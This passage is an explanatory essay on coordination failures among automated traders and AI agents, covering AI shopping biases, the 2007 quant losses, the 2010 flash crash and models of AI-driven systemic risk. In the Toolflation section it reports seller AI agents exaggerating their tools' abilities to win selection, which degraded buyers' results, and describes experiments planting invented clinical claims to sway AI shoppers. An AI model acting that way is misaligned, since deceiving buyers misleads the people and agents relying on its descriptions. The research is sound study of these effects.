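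Newer tests vary the order of a list, not when offers arrive, so they don't settle whether current agents still take the first offer. They do suggest that it is mainly small models that pick the first item regardless of what it is. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between real New York hotels and swapped the order each time. Five models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, picked the first-listed hotel in 88–100% of cases. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to differences between the hotels, though some still favoured one position.

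A milder bias, toward the first option presented, appears when an agent has little basis for choosing between the options. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that AI shoppers chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when the sales cues being tested had little influence.

### Many agents, one product

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, used a mock online store called ACES to study what agents buy when their owners have no particular preferences. Each agent saw eight products in two rows of four, in random order. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it about 25% of the time. Some staplers never sold.

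A product's position on the page strongly affected whether agents chose it. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row raised its chance of selection about fivefold, from 4.5%. GPT-4.1 preferred the left column and Gemini the right half of the page. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. The bias also changed between versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which favored the bottom row in preview and the top row after its official release.

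Concentrated buying is not by itself a coordination failure. If a thousand agents choose the same good stapler, the factory can make more. The bias towards certain positions is not a coordination failure either, since an agent would show it even if it were the only shopper. The restaurant problem arises only when stock is limited, as with hotel rooms, and products in ACES could not sell out.

Purchases could still lead to more purchases by generating reviews. In the statistical model that Allouah and colleagues fitted, the odds that GPT-4.1 picks one product over another scale with the ratio of their review counts raised to the power 0.739. Because this power is below 1, a lead in reviews alone fades. A product with ten times as many reviews as an otherwise equal rival sells only about 5.5 times as much, so the ratio of their review counts falls as new reviews come in.

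The loop does magnify small differences in appeal. Suppose buyers leave reviews at the same rate for both products, and GPT-4.1 would choose one of them 1.2 times as often as the other at equal review counts. Their sales would eventually settle at a ratio of 1.2 raised to the power 1/(1 − 0.739), or about 2 to 1. Replacing 0.739 with Claude Sonnet 4's 0.415 gives a ratio of about 1.4 to 1. The feedback line predicts this amplification by weak complements. These ratios extrapolate well beyond the one-off choices behind the estimates, so they are a better guide to the mechanism than to the size of the effect.

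Market concentration also depends on which models people use. On the same hotel tasks, Kireyev found that GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Microsoft's small Phi-4 Mini at $393. Models in the same family can differ too. GPT-5.4 would pay about $107 more for one extra point in the review score, while the smallest model in its family would pay about $500 more. A mixture of models should therefore spread bookings more than copies of one model would, though each customer won't necessarily get the right hotel.

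### When every seller uses the same tactic

Sellers have begun to write product descriptions for AI readers, a practice called generative engine optimization. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) studied what happens as more sellers do this. They gave GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products with identical ratings, prices and ingredients. In each list, one product was from a real brand, such as CeraVe, and the other nine were from invented brands. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials.

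Chu and Hou then added an invented clinical trial to the descriptions of some of the fictional brands. The real brand's description stayed neutral.

| Fictional brands making the claim | Real brand's share of recommendations | Share of each brand making the claim | Share of each fictional brand not making it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – | 0% |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% | 0% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% | 0% |
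| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% | 0% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% | – |

The claim works for one brand because it sets that brand apart. When all nine make it, it no longer distinguishes them, and the models mostly recommend the familiar name. Chu and Hou call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves everyone worse off than if all had held back. Their figures don't quite fit, because the fictional brands got nothing when none of them made the claim and 0.7% each when all did, a tiny improvement. Holding back didn't lower a brand's share either, since it was zero to begin with. The fictional brands do lose the chance to take turns. If only one made the claim at a time, each would average about 8.9% of recommendations.

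Better forecasts of what rivals will do wouldn't help the sellers, because making the claim beats holding back at every level of adoption that Chu and Hou tested. A brand gains most from the claim when it correctly expects its rivals to stay honest, so the sellers' interests conflict. The models' preference for familiar names is a separate bias that appears even with a single shopper. It is also weak, since a fictional brand won half the time with a rating advantage of less than a tenth of a star. The preference should therefore matter most for products that are nearly identical on paper.

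In Chu and Hou's experiment, the researchers decided which brands would exaggerate. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) left that decision to the seller agents, whose products were real data-collection tools that differed in quality. Ten tools competed to answer 360 questions about Amazon products, and another ten did the same for Instagram accounts. The buyers were coding agents running Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and they saw only each tool's description. Every round, each seller agent could rewrite its tool's description, solely to get selected more often.

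Sellers running each of the five models came to exaggerate their tools' abilities in the descriptions. With four of the models, the exaggeration was mild and buyers did about as well as before. Sellers running the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, copied the most successful descriptions until the tools looked alike. On Amazon, the buyers' success rate then fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% they would get by choosing at random. They chose the most capable tool 11% of the time, down from about 63%.

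Those buyers picked the first tool on the list for 61–79% of the questions, compared with 8–25% in the other markets. So even strong current models choose by position, but only once the descriptions have stopped being useful. Choosing this way did little harm in itself, because the order was random and the buyers had no better way to choose. The harm came from the sellers' exaggeration, which helped some of them. Tools that could answer almost nothing attracted no buyers at first but ended up with between a quarter and two fifths of the choices.

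## Market episodes involving automated traders

Sellers' programs have also gone wrong together in real markets. In spring 2011, two Amazon sellers, profnath and bordeebook, each offered a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. Eisen (2011) reports in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that a colleague who went to buy a copy found the cheaper of the two priced at $1,730,045.91, while used copies started at $35.54.

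Eisen worked out the sellers' pricing rules by watching their prices. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. A few hours later, bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Together, these steps multiplied prices by about 1.268 a day, doubling them roughly every three days. At that rate, a price of $135 would take about seven weeks to reach the peak of $23,698,655.93, which came on 18 April. In the feedback line, a is 0 and b is 1.268, so the only fixed point is zero and any other price moves away from it.

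Profnath's rule makes sense for a seller that wants to slightly undercut a rival whose price reflects what buyers will pay. Eisen suspects that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, which would explain the markup. On that reading, both rules kept working as intended, because profnath was always cheaper and bordeebook's price always covered the cost of buying profnath's copy. But each rule used the rival's price as independent information about the book, when that price was mostly based on the seller's own earlier price.

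The spiral depended on both programs, because if either seller had kept its price fixed, the other's program would have adjusted once and stopped. It was also a plain design mistake, since a price ceiling in either program would have ended it. On 19 April, profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Four days later, Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the book at $237.19 and rising, apparently because someone had corrected the price but not the pricing rules.

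### The quantitative funds in August 2007

Between 6 and 9 August 2007, some of the most successful hedge funds reported record losses. These funds used computer models to rank shares. They bought the shares that ranked high and sold short the ones that ranked low, selling shares they had borrowed, so that rises and falls in the whole market would roughly cancel out. The funds also borrowed money heavily, and positions worth 4 to 10 times a fund's own capital were common.

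Khandani and Lo (2008), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, propose that one or more large funds began closing their positions in July 2007. Their selling lowered the prices of shares that other funds also held, and their buying back of borrowed shares raised the prices of shares that other funds had also sold short. Funds with similar positions lost money on both and cut their own positions, which caused further losses at other funds.

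The more a fund borrows, the larger the share of its positions it has to close when prices move against it. Suppose a fund has 100 of its own capital, 400 in shares it has bought and 400 in shares it has sold short. If the shares it bought fall by 2% and the shares it shorted rise by 2%, the fund loses 16 and has 84 left. To get back to positions of 8 times its capital, it has to shrink them from 800 to 672, or by 16%. After the same price moves, a fund that started at 4 times its capital would have to close only 8%.

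Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated simple strategies on actual share prices. One strategy bought shares that had just fallen relative to the others, sold those that had risen, and closed the trades five minutes later. A market maker, a trader who stands ready to buy and sell, earns money in roughly the same way. The strategy loses money when prices keep moving in the same direction instead of reversing.

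| Date in August 2007 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average five-minute return, in hundredths of a percent | 4.3 | −1.3 | −1.1 | −18.7 | −9.8 | −4.4 | −4.9 | 5.4 |

Khandani and Lo suggest that the losses on 6 and 7 August alerted market makers to more selling than they could absorb, and that some left the market on the 8th. Hedge funds that act as market makers have no duty to stay. There had been an earlier sign of trouble, because by 26 July a trade of a given size moved prices about 50% more than on 2 July. (Khandani and Lo also equate a $5,000 trade on the later date with one of about $353,000 on the earlier date, but that comparison depends heavily on the logarithm in their formula.)

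A fund that borrows this much acts as if it can sell its shares at close to the current price. It usually can if no other large holder is selling. When many funds hold the same shares and have to sell together, their sales push the price below the level each was counting on. Once the selling had started, any fund that expected others to sell had a reason to sell before them, and those sales helped make the expectation come true.

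Prices reversed on 10 August. By the close on the 13th, the five portfolios that Khandani and Lo simulated were within 2% of their value on the morning of the 8th, so a fund that kept its positions recovered most or all of its losses. Funds that chose to sell would therefore have done better if all of them had waited. A fund whose lenders wanted their money back could not wait, and correctly predicting what other funds would do would not have saved it that week.

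It is less clear that a coordination failure started the episode. A firm with losses on mortgages may have sold its shares because they were the easiest to sell. Or several managers may each have decided to borrow less, without realising how many others held the same positions. Only the second explanation begins with funds misjudging one another. Khandani and Lo can't tell which is right, and they call their conclusions speculative. The trading data also don't show which sales a program made and which a manager ordered.

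The funds' risk models seem to have left out the other funds. An earlier paper of the same name by Khandani and Lo quotes David Viniar, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, on "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If price moves followed a bell curve, even one that large should essentially never happen. The models probably estimated risk from past price changes, which included few days when the funds all sold at once.

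### The flash crash, minute by minute

Researchers had much better data on the crash of 6 May 2010 because they could follow individual trading accounts. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint staff report that September. Most of the timeline below comes from FOW's summary of that report, *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The details of the last half-second before the trading pause come from Duffy's 2010 testimony for CME, the exchange. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs trade very often and hold each contract only briefly.

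| New York time, p.m. | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company's program starts selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Share prices are already down about 2.5% on the day, and standing orders to buy E-minis have shrunk from $6 billion to $2.65 billion. |
| 2:32–2:41 | High-frequency traders are among the buyers and build up a holding of about 3,300 contracts. |
| 2:41–2:44 | They sell about 2,000 contracts. The price falls by about 3%. |
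| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, many of them with each other, but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7%, and buy orders dwindle to $58 million. |
| 2:45:28 | The price drops 12.75 points in about half a second as several traders sell 1,100 contracts. The exchange pauses trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price soon begins to recover. |
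| 2:51 | The mutual fund company's program stops selling. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its level before the drop. |

The selling program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Heavy trading often means there are plenty of buyers, as this rule implies, but here high-frequency traders were producing volume by passing the same contracts around. Marron (2010) points out in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* that selling raised the volume, which in turn made the program sell faster.

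The strength of the loop depended on how often each contract changed hands. If each contract the program sold changed hands five times, it would add five to the volume, and the program would sell 0.45 more contracts in the next minute. Repeated over several minutes, this would raise sales by about 80%. The loop would sustain itself only if each contract changed hands more than 11 times. It could compress the selling into a shorter time but not increase the total, which was fixed at 75,000 contracts. On 6 May the company sold them in about 20 minutes. It had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number, partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account.

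The high-frequency traders' programs also relied on the expectation that others would buy from them. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) identified 16 high-frequency trading accounts among the 15,422 that traded E-minis that day. Together they rarely held more than 4,000 contracts, so they needed to resell quickly what they bought. One could usually sell a contract to another, but trading among themselves could not reduce the group's combined holdings.

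In the version later published in the *Journal of Finance*, Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between these traders' holdings and price changes was the same during the fall as on the three previous days. The programs could trade on 6 May as they always did and still produce a different result, because there were so few other buyers.

The buyers' absence looks more like a run. Some firms' systems shut down automatically after the large price moves, and people then had to decide whether to restart them. Some suspected faulty data, while others feared a disaster they hadn't heard about yet. They also worried that the exchanges would cancel trades. If a firm bought a share cheaply and sold futures to offset the risk, a cancelled purchase would leave it with only the short futures position. The exchanges did cancel more than 20,000 trades, all at prices at least 60% away from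 those at 2:40.

Each firm had more reason to stay out because few others were buying. Trading in individual shares became far more disorderly than trading in the E-mini. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and recovered to $39.51 by 2:50.

During the five-second pause in E-mini trading, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. This gave buyers a chance to return. The exchange then set a new price by auction, so a trader who waited to see other orders didn't lose out to someone faster. The mutual fund company had sold only about 35,000 of its contracts by the time of the pause. It sold the other 40,000 or so in the next six minutes, while the price was rising. Its order alone therefore can't explain how far the price fell, and the number of willing buyers must have mattered too.

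### The dispute over the cause

The regulators' staff considered the large order the main trigger, on a day when the market was already nervous. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined every order millisecond by millisecond and found this explanation consistent with the data. They also compared the day with 9 August 2011, when the exchange handled a record number of messages in similarly tense conditions. Prices moved similarly that afternoon but did not suddenly plunge, so heavy electronic traffic is not enough to cause a crash.

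In 2015, American authorities named another suspect in the 2010 flash crash, a London trader called Navinder Singh Sarao. They accused him of spoofing, which means misleading others about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and also admitted the allegations in the CFTC's civil complaint as part of a proposed settlement (CFTC, 2016). He was sentenced to a year of home detention (*Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, Los Angeles Times, 2020).

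Sarao's plea shows that Sarao spoofed the market, but not that the spoofing caused the crash. Most of Sarao's orders were well above the current price, and Aldrich and colleagues found that order imbalances that far away were almost unrelated to later price changes. They conclude that Sarao very probably didn't cause the crash, though they can't rule out that some programs were looking for such imbalances and withdrew because of them. If that happened, the failure would have begun with deception, and an accurate forecast of Sarao's behaviour would have prevented it.

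Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, emphasise the traders who normally keep futures and share prices in line by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. Their trading lets a large seller of futures reach buyers in the share market as well. Menkveld and Yueshen find suggestive evidence that this link broke down, leaving the seller to rely on buyers in the futures market, even though the two markets together may have had enough buyers.

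The cause of the recovery is also uncertain. Aldrich and colleagues found that, starting at about the same time as the crash, reports of trades in SPY, a fund that tracks the same index as the E-mini, were increasingly delayed. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system started to label the trades as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Buyers may have returned because they could now tell which prices were out of date, rather than because of the pause. The pause and the first late labels came so close together that their effects are hard to separate, and Aldrich and colleagues call this finding preliminary. The regulators' staff did not consider data delays the main cause of the crash.

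The strongest alternative to explanations based on traders' expectations is that traders lacked the capacity to absorb the order. High-frequency traders and slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, and the company wanted to sell 75,000. Firms with so little capacity would demand a lower price even if they predicted each other's behavior perfectly. Limited capacity is probably why the price began to fall, but it is a poor explanation for Accenture trading at one cent, since a minute later buyers were willing to pay almost $40. Those buyers had either left or not yet arrived, and many of the reasons firms gave for leaving concerned what others might know or do.

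### Forced sales in crypto markets

On 10 October 2025, cryptocurrency exchanges closed large numbers of traders' positions as prices fell, under a fixed rule called liquidation. A trader who puts up 100 to buy 1,000 worth of a currency has borrowed 900, so a 10% fall wipes out the trader's own money. The exchange's program then closes the position by selling the currency before the loss grows.

These sales can trigger more sales. Suppose the price is 100 and three groups of traders hold positions worth 20, 10 and 5 times their own money. Their positions close at prices of 95, 90 and 80, ignoring the safety margin that exchanges require. If bad news takes the price to 95, the first group's positions close. If those sales push the price to 89, the second group's positions close too, and if that takes the price to 79, so do the third group's. A 5% shock has then become a 21% fall. If the first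 group's sales had pushed the price only to 91, the chain would have stopped.

Once a chain of liquidations has started, better forecasts do little to help traders who can't add collateral. Their mistake was to borrow earlier as if other traders' positions would not affect the price. Quantitative funds made much the same mistake in 2007.

The size of a wave of liquidations does not measure what AI agents decided. Agents may have opened some of the positions, but the exchange closes them at the same price whether the owner is a person, a simple script or a language model. Evidence that AI agents drove a crash would have to come from sales they chose to make before reaching the liquidation limit, or from offers to buy that they withdrew. To find these, researchers would need account-level records like the ones Kirilenko and colleagues had, and would need to know which accounts AI agents controlled.

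### How far language models trade real money

The Amazon spiral and the crashes of 2007 and 2010 happened years before language models could trade. Research on LLM traders has since grown quickly. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed work up to the end of September 2026 and identified 80 studies of systems that produce orders or portfolio changes. Studies could qualify with tests in live markets, simulations or benchmarks, or with backtests, which replay past prices. Only 47 of the 80 explicitly accounted for trading costs.

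The amount of real money these agents trade remains unclear. A count of studies can't establish it, and the estimate that Anand and colleagues cite for machine-learning trading doesn't give a separate figure for language models.

Backtests are particularly poor at detecting coordination failures because past prices don't move when the agent being tested sells, and other traders don't react to it. In July 2007, a model like those the quantitative funds used could have passed a backtest with excellent results, because the danger came from how many funds were using similar models.

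Parts of the older record should still apply to LLM agents. A lender that demands repayment forces a sale no matter what kind of program chose the investment. An LLM agent may also hand its orders to a conventional program for execution. If that program follows trading volume without regard to price, the agent's careful reasoning doesn't remove the flaw.

Other parts of these episodes may not carry over to language models. A model that had to approve each new price for the fly book might well have flagged the first million-dollar one, since it would have learned roughly what books cost. A model that writes out its reasoning is also too slow to trade as the high-frequency traders did on 6 May 2010, when they passed contracts around within fractions of a second. Its role that day would have been closer to that of the people who had to decide whether to switch their firms' systems back on. Those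 people gave various reasons for hesitating, and some kept trading. Many copies of one model, given the same alarming prices, might all stay out of the market, or they might split as the copies in the mutual fund experiment did.

The record also can't provide a failure rate for any kind of program, because these episodes are well known for being spectacular, and nobody counts the days when similar programs met similar conditions without incident. The fly book's price spiral came to light only because a biologist needed a copy. Eisen thought it impossible that he had stumbled on the only such spiral, and most of the others would have involved products that nobody was looking for.

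## Systemic risk and the argument from similar models

The quantitative funds of August 2007 held similar positions without knowing it, and they got into trouble when they had to sell at the same time. Many warnings about AI in finance describe the same thing on a larger scale. They concern systemic risk, the risk that trouble spreads until a market or financial system stops doing its job. The suspected cause is monoculture, the reliance of many agents on the same or similar models, data or rules. The argument has four premises:

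1. Many agents will rely on a few models.
2. Similar models form similar beliefs.
3. Agents with similar beliefs trade at the same time.
4. Borrowing, thin markets and speed turn those trades into a market-wide failure.

The argument fails if any of its four premises is false, but agents might still sell together for another reason, such as a selling rule they all follow.

### How few models agents rely on

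Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, reports that one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. Three providers received 88% of what businesses spent to build on models. The Herfindahl index, a standard measure of concentration that sums the squared market shares, is 0.66 for chatbots and about 0.28 for business spending, the same as in markets with 1.5 and 3.6 equal-sized providers. True concentration may be higher, because several consumer products run on the same models.

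Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, expect costs to keep the number of models small. Only the largest banks can afford to develop their own systems, so mid-sized banks will have to buy from a few vendors. If so, the institutions with the biggest trades may be the least likely to use the same model as another institution.

For markets, the first premise is still largely a forecast. The figures above are weak evidence of who trades on a model's advice. In a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors that Kohli cites, 62% used AI tools for investment decisions, but only 22% used them to help with portfolio decisions, and neither figure counts agents that place orders themselves. According to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England warns AI agents could need new rules*, a Cambridge survey found that 52% of finance firms already use agentic AI. But in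 the speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

### Whether similar models form similar beliefs

Kohli's study is a simulation of AI agents that manage household savings. It splits each agent's view of a share into a part that all models have in common, a part specific to the provider and a part specific to the client. Let ρ be the proportion of the variation between models' views that all providers share, H the Herfindahl index and h the proportion of an agent's view that comes from the client's own circumstances. The correlation between two agents' views is then

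(1 − h) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)H].

With ρ = 0.48, H = 0.66 and h = 0.4, the correlation is about 0.49. However many clients there are, their average view varies as much as the average of two independent investors. Splitting the clients evenly among countless providers would raise the equivalent number of independent investors only to 3.5, because all models would still have a part in common.

The value of ρ comes from a simulation of language-model traders. Another study that Kohli cites found a correlation of 0.78 between two leading models' readings of market sentiment. But Kohli gives no source for the value of h and varies it from 0.2 to 0.9 in other runs. At 0.9, the agents would be as varied as about 12 independent investors instead of two. So how much an assistant tailors its advice to the client can matter more than the number of providers.

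In the mutual fund experiment, identical copies of DeepSeek's R1 disagreed about what the others would do when the fundamentals were ambiguous, but agreed when the fundamentals were clearly good or bad. This is direct evidence against the premise that copies of the same model will hold the same beliefs, but only for ambiguous cases.

Different models can also make the same choice when one option looks obvious. In the tests with two servers, four models from two companies sent nearly all their requests to the same server.

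Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, suggest that agents can be alike in a way that their forecasts don't reveal. In their model, an agent forecasts in two steps. It first turns the state of the market, S, into a set of features, h(S), and then weights those features to get an expected return. Two agents have similar representations if they extract similar features, even if they weight them differently. Qiu and Han measure the distance between representations as the square root of the average of ‖hᵢ(S) − hⱼ(S)‖² over the market states of interest. They relate it to the distance between forecasts by

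forecast distance ≤ C₁ × difference in weights + C₂ × representation distance,

where C₁ and C₂ are constants.

The concern is that agents built on similar models may share blind spots. If every agent looks only at prices and trading volume, they may all miss that lenders are about to demand their money back. Even agents that disagree about most things on ordinary days could make this mistake together.

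The inequality only puts an upper limit on how much such agents disagree, so it doesn't establish that they come to agree under stress. Suppose two agents both reduce the market to a single feature, the latest price change. After any fall, one expects half of it to reverse, and the other expects a further fall half as large. After a 2% fall they forecast +1% and −1%, and after a 10% fall they forecast +5% and −5%. The gap between their forecasts grows from 2 to 10 percentage points even though they represent the market identically.

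Qiu and Han treat the link to crises as a hypothesis. They plan to choose the market's parameters so that the simulation matches eight features of real trading, such as how far orders move prices on the most volatile days. They would then compare two groups of agents, first in calm conditions and then after a series of shocks. Forecasts would vary equally within each group, but representations would vary more in one group than in the other. This would be a good test, but the draft reports no results from it.

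### From beliefs to simultaneous selling

Agents can agree about which shares to hold without selling the whole market together. If a million agents come to prefer one drug company to another, they buy the first and sell the second, and a broad index barely moves. Kohli's simulation separates this kind of trading from market-wide selling.

Each simulated client has between 30% and 90% of their savings in the shares of 20 large American companies and the rest in cash. The simulation generates prices by reshuffling real daily returns from 1990 to 2022 in blocks of about 20 days and adding the effect of the agents' own trades. An agent revises its views only when its client starts a conversation, which becomes more likely after a large market move. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, though Kohli bases the correlation between their views on research into real language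 models.

A separate risk check runs every day. Half of the agents have a volatility target, which reduces a client's shareholdings when prices become more volatile. If annual volatility rises from 20% to 40%, a client's allocation to shares falls from 60% to 30%, regardless of the agent's assessment of the companies. Three in ten agents have a loss limit, which halves a client's holdings once the portfolio has fallen more than 15% from its peak.

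The price effect is proportional to the square root of the orders that the market hasn't yet absorbed, so four times as much selling moves prices twice as far. Kohli mainly measures how far the agents push the index down over five days, using the fall that is exceeded in just 1% of five-day periods. This fall was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5% and 2.16% when they managed 15%.

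Kohli tested whether AI-style management was responsible by giving identical views to a conventional automated adviser, which reviewed clients once a month on staggered dates. Bad falls were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large with the AI agents as with the conventional adviser. The AI agents checked every client's risk daily and traded immediately, so more of them sold at the same time.

The number of providers made almost no difference to the size of the bad fall. When Kohli replaced today's chatbot market shares with ten equal providers and kept the same clients and underlying returns, the size of the fall changed by 0.2%, with a margin of error of 5%. When the agents instead had varied settings for their selling rules, the fall shrank by 52%.

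Kohli concludes that reliance on a few models causes crowding in individual shares but not market-wide selling. The evidence for the first claim is weaker than it seems. When agents held stronger views, large swings in single shares relative to the index grew from 3.27% to 4.45%. Making advice more personal reduced these swings by 15%, but spreading clients across more providers reduced them by only about 5%. In this simulation, crowding depends on how strong and how similar the agents' views are, and the number of providers has little effect on that similarity.

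In one set of runs where agents held strong views, a single provider even looked safer than fully independent views, with a bad fall of 1.44% compared with 2.05%. Kohli attributes this to the square-root rule, which means that crowding in individual shares can soften a fall in the index. If agents have bought 4 units of one share and sold 4 units of another, and then sell 1 unit of each, the first share's price effect drops from √4 to √3 and the second's from −√4 to −√5, an average fall of about 0.25. In two shares with no earlier imbalance, the same sales would cause an average fall of 1.

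That advantage shouldn't count for much. The baseline market, apparently the same in both sets of runs, had a bad fall of 1.41% in one and 1.95% in the other, so differences of this size can come from chance. When Kohli made price effects proportional to orders, the advantage mostly disappeared. The more important result is that even then, concentration didn't make the falls worse.

The simulation also omits borrowing, outside investors who would buy cheap shares, and agents' expectations about one another, all of which matter to the argument. Without those expectations, the agents can't start a self-fulfilling run. The importance of automated selling also partly reflects Kohli's choice of how many agents have volatility targets and loss limits.

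Shared selling rules have a precedent. Before the crash of October 1987, investors had $60–90 billion in shares under "portfolio insurance", which used formulas to sell as prices fell. Those investors didn't need to agree about any company to follow the same selling rule.

Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. In the 2020 crisis, the market fell 39.7% without the agents and a further 8.6 percentage points with them. The agents deepened the 1998 fall by 2.5 points. They made the 2008 fall 1.5 points shallower, because they had sold early and began to buy back before the market reached its low. These replays suggest that fast crashes are the main danger. This danger would be hard to see in ordinary statistics, since agents with 15% of the market raised annual volatility only from 19.5% to 19.7%.

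### Shared misinformation

Concentration matters much more when something goes wrong at a provider. Kohli simulated five days of false pessimism, like that a compromised data feed might cause, and measured how far the index fell compared with the same market without the false signal.

| Agents that receive the false signal | Largest extra fall in the index |
|---|---|
| All agents, through every provider | 1.22% |
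| About 80%, through the largest chatbot provider | 1.05% |
| 40%, through the largest business provider | 0.67% |
| 10%, through one of ten equal providers | 0.19% |

An error at the dominant chatbot provider does more than five times as much damage as the same error at one of ten equal providers. But when every model accepts the same false report, having more providers gives no protection. With ten equal providers, the fall was 1.28%.

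Ten providers also give an attacker ten targets. If each is as likely to fail as a dominant provider would be, false signals will be more frequent but smaller. That is probably better for a financial system, which can absorb several small shocks more easily than one large one.

These results also qualify the claim that similar beliefs only move money between companies. The false signal made agents pessimistic about the market as a whole, and the index fell. Agents' everyday views had little effect on the index because they were mostly about which shares to prefer.

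### Why crises could become more abrupt

A small shock can do much more damage if investors worry about what other investors will do. Danielsson and Uthemann model this as a global game in the July 2025 version of their paper. Investors either run, by selling or withdrawing funding, or stay. A crisis occurs if the proportion who run reaches θ, the system's resilience. Staying costs c and pays b if there is no crisis, and running pays 0.

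As in the redemption game, an investor at the cutoff considers every proportion of runners equally likely, so the chance of avoiding a crisis is θ. Staying breaks even when b × θ = c, which gives a cutoff of

θ* = c / b.

AI may give each investor more accurate private information. The table shows the effect if c/b is 0.4 and errors are evenly spread within the stated range.

| Resilience (θ) | Proportion who run, errors up to 0.1 | Proportion who run, errors up to 0.025 |
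|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 15% | 0% |
| 0.41 | 35% | 20% |
| 0.39 | 45% | 60% |
| 0.35 | 65% | 100% |

Better information doesn't make crises more frequent, because a crisis still occurs only when resilience is below 0.4. It removes needless selling when the system is sound, but it also makes a run more complete when the system is unsound. A regulator who watches withdrawals would see fewer early signs of trouble.

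Investors may also rely more on the same public information, which can make several self-fulfilling outcomes possible again. Danielsson and Uthemann think AI makes this more likely, because different systems use overlapping training data and the same few data vendors. But more accurate private signals have the opposite effect, because they give each investor less reason to rely on public information. The model doesn't show which effect is stronger.

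Speed enters through the chance of getting out. AI agents, a proportion μ of all investors, always succeed when they run, while human investors succeed with probability p. The cutoff becomes

θ* = (c / b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ].

If c/b is 0.4 and p is 0.5, the cutoff is 0.2 with no AI agents, 0.3 when half of investors are AI agents and 0.4 when all are. A system with a resilience of 0.25 is therefore safe when all investors are human but fails when AI agents replace half of them. When people try to leave and can't, their money stays in the system. Agents that always get out withdraw more money, which gives everyone else more reason to run.

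This part of the model assumes that fast agents can always get out, even if everyone runs at once, but no one can sell in a market without buyers. The game also doesn't model how long a crisis lasts, so the equations don't support the prediction that crises lasting days or weeks could shrink to minutes or hours. That prediction rests on how fast machines trade and on cases such as the flash crash. It is plausible, but the flash crash was also over within about half an hour, and a fast fall does less harm if the recovery is equally fast.

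Danielsson and Uthemann also warn that AI may be least reliable when its decisions matter most. Institutions come to trust a system because it performs well on routine decisions, and then give it more important ones. Each crisis differs in its details, so past data may not prepare the system for the next one. Human managers have the same problem, as the risk models of 2007 showed. But if several institutions trust similar systems, their mistakes are more likely to coincide.

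### How much feedback adds

Sales grow into a crisis only if they cause more sales. If each 1% fall in prices causes enough selling to push them down a further κ%, an initial fall ends up 1/(1 − κ) times as large. When κ reaches 1, the fall doesn't stop on its own.

Borrowing raises κ because it forces larger sales after a loss, as in August 2007. Thin markets also raise it because each sale moves the price further. In Kohli's simulation, the estimated κ reached only 0.06, which makes a fall about 6% larger, even when every agent had a selling rule and price effects were proportional to orders. The bad five-day falls in those runs were still severe, at 10.5% when agents managed 20% of the market. Most of the decline came from how much agents sold at the same time, not from sales that triggered further sales.

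Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, estimate much stronger feedback, though of a different kind. Their key equation is

r = φρβ / λ′,

and extreme losses grow by a factor of 1/(1 − r). Here φ is the proportion of institutions that use AI, and ρ is the correlation between their signals. β measures how strongly a wrong price changes what the asset is really worth, for example by making it harder for a company to borrow. λ′ measures how far orders move the price.

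AI forecasts are performative in this model, because they move prices, prices change the fundamentals, and the systems then retrain on the result. Similar signals multiply extreme losses only when this feedback is present. If β is zero, r is also zero, and similar signals still make prices more volatile.

Meng and Chen set φ at about 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28. They give r a range of 0.15 to 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18–54% larger. But the product of those three values is only 0.118, so r falls in that range only if λ′ is between about 0.34 and 0.78. The main text gives no estimate of λ′.

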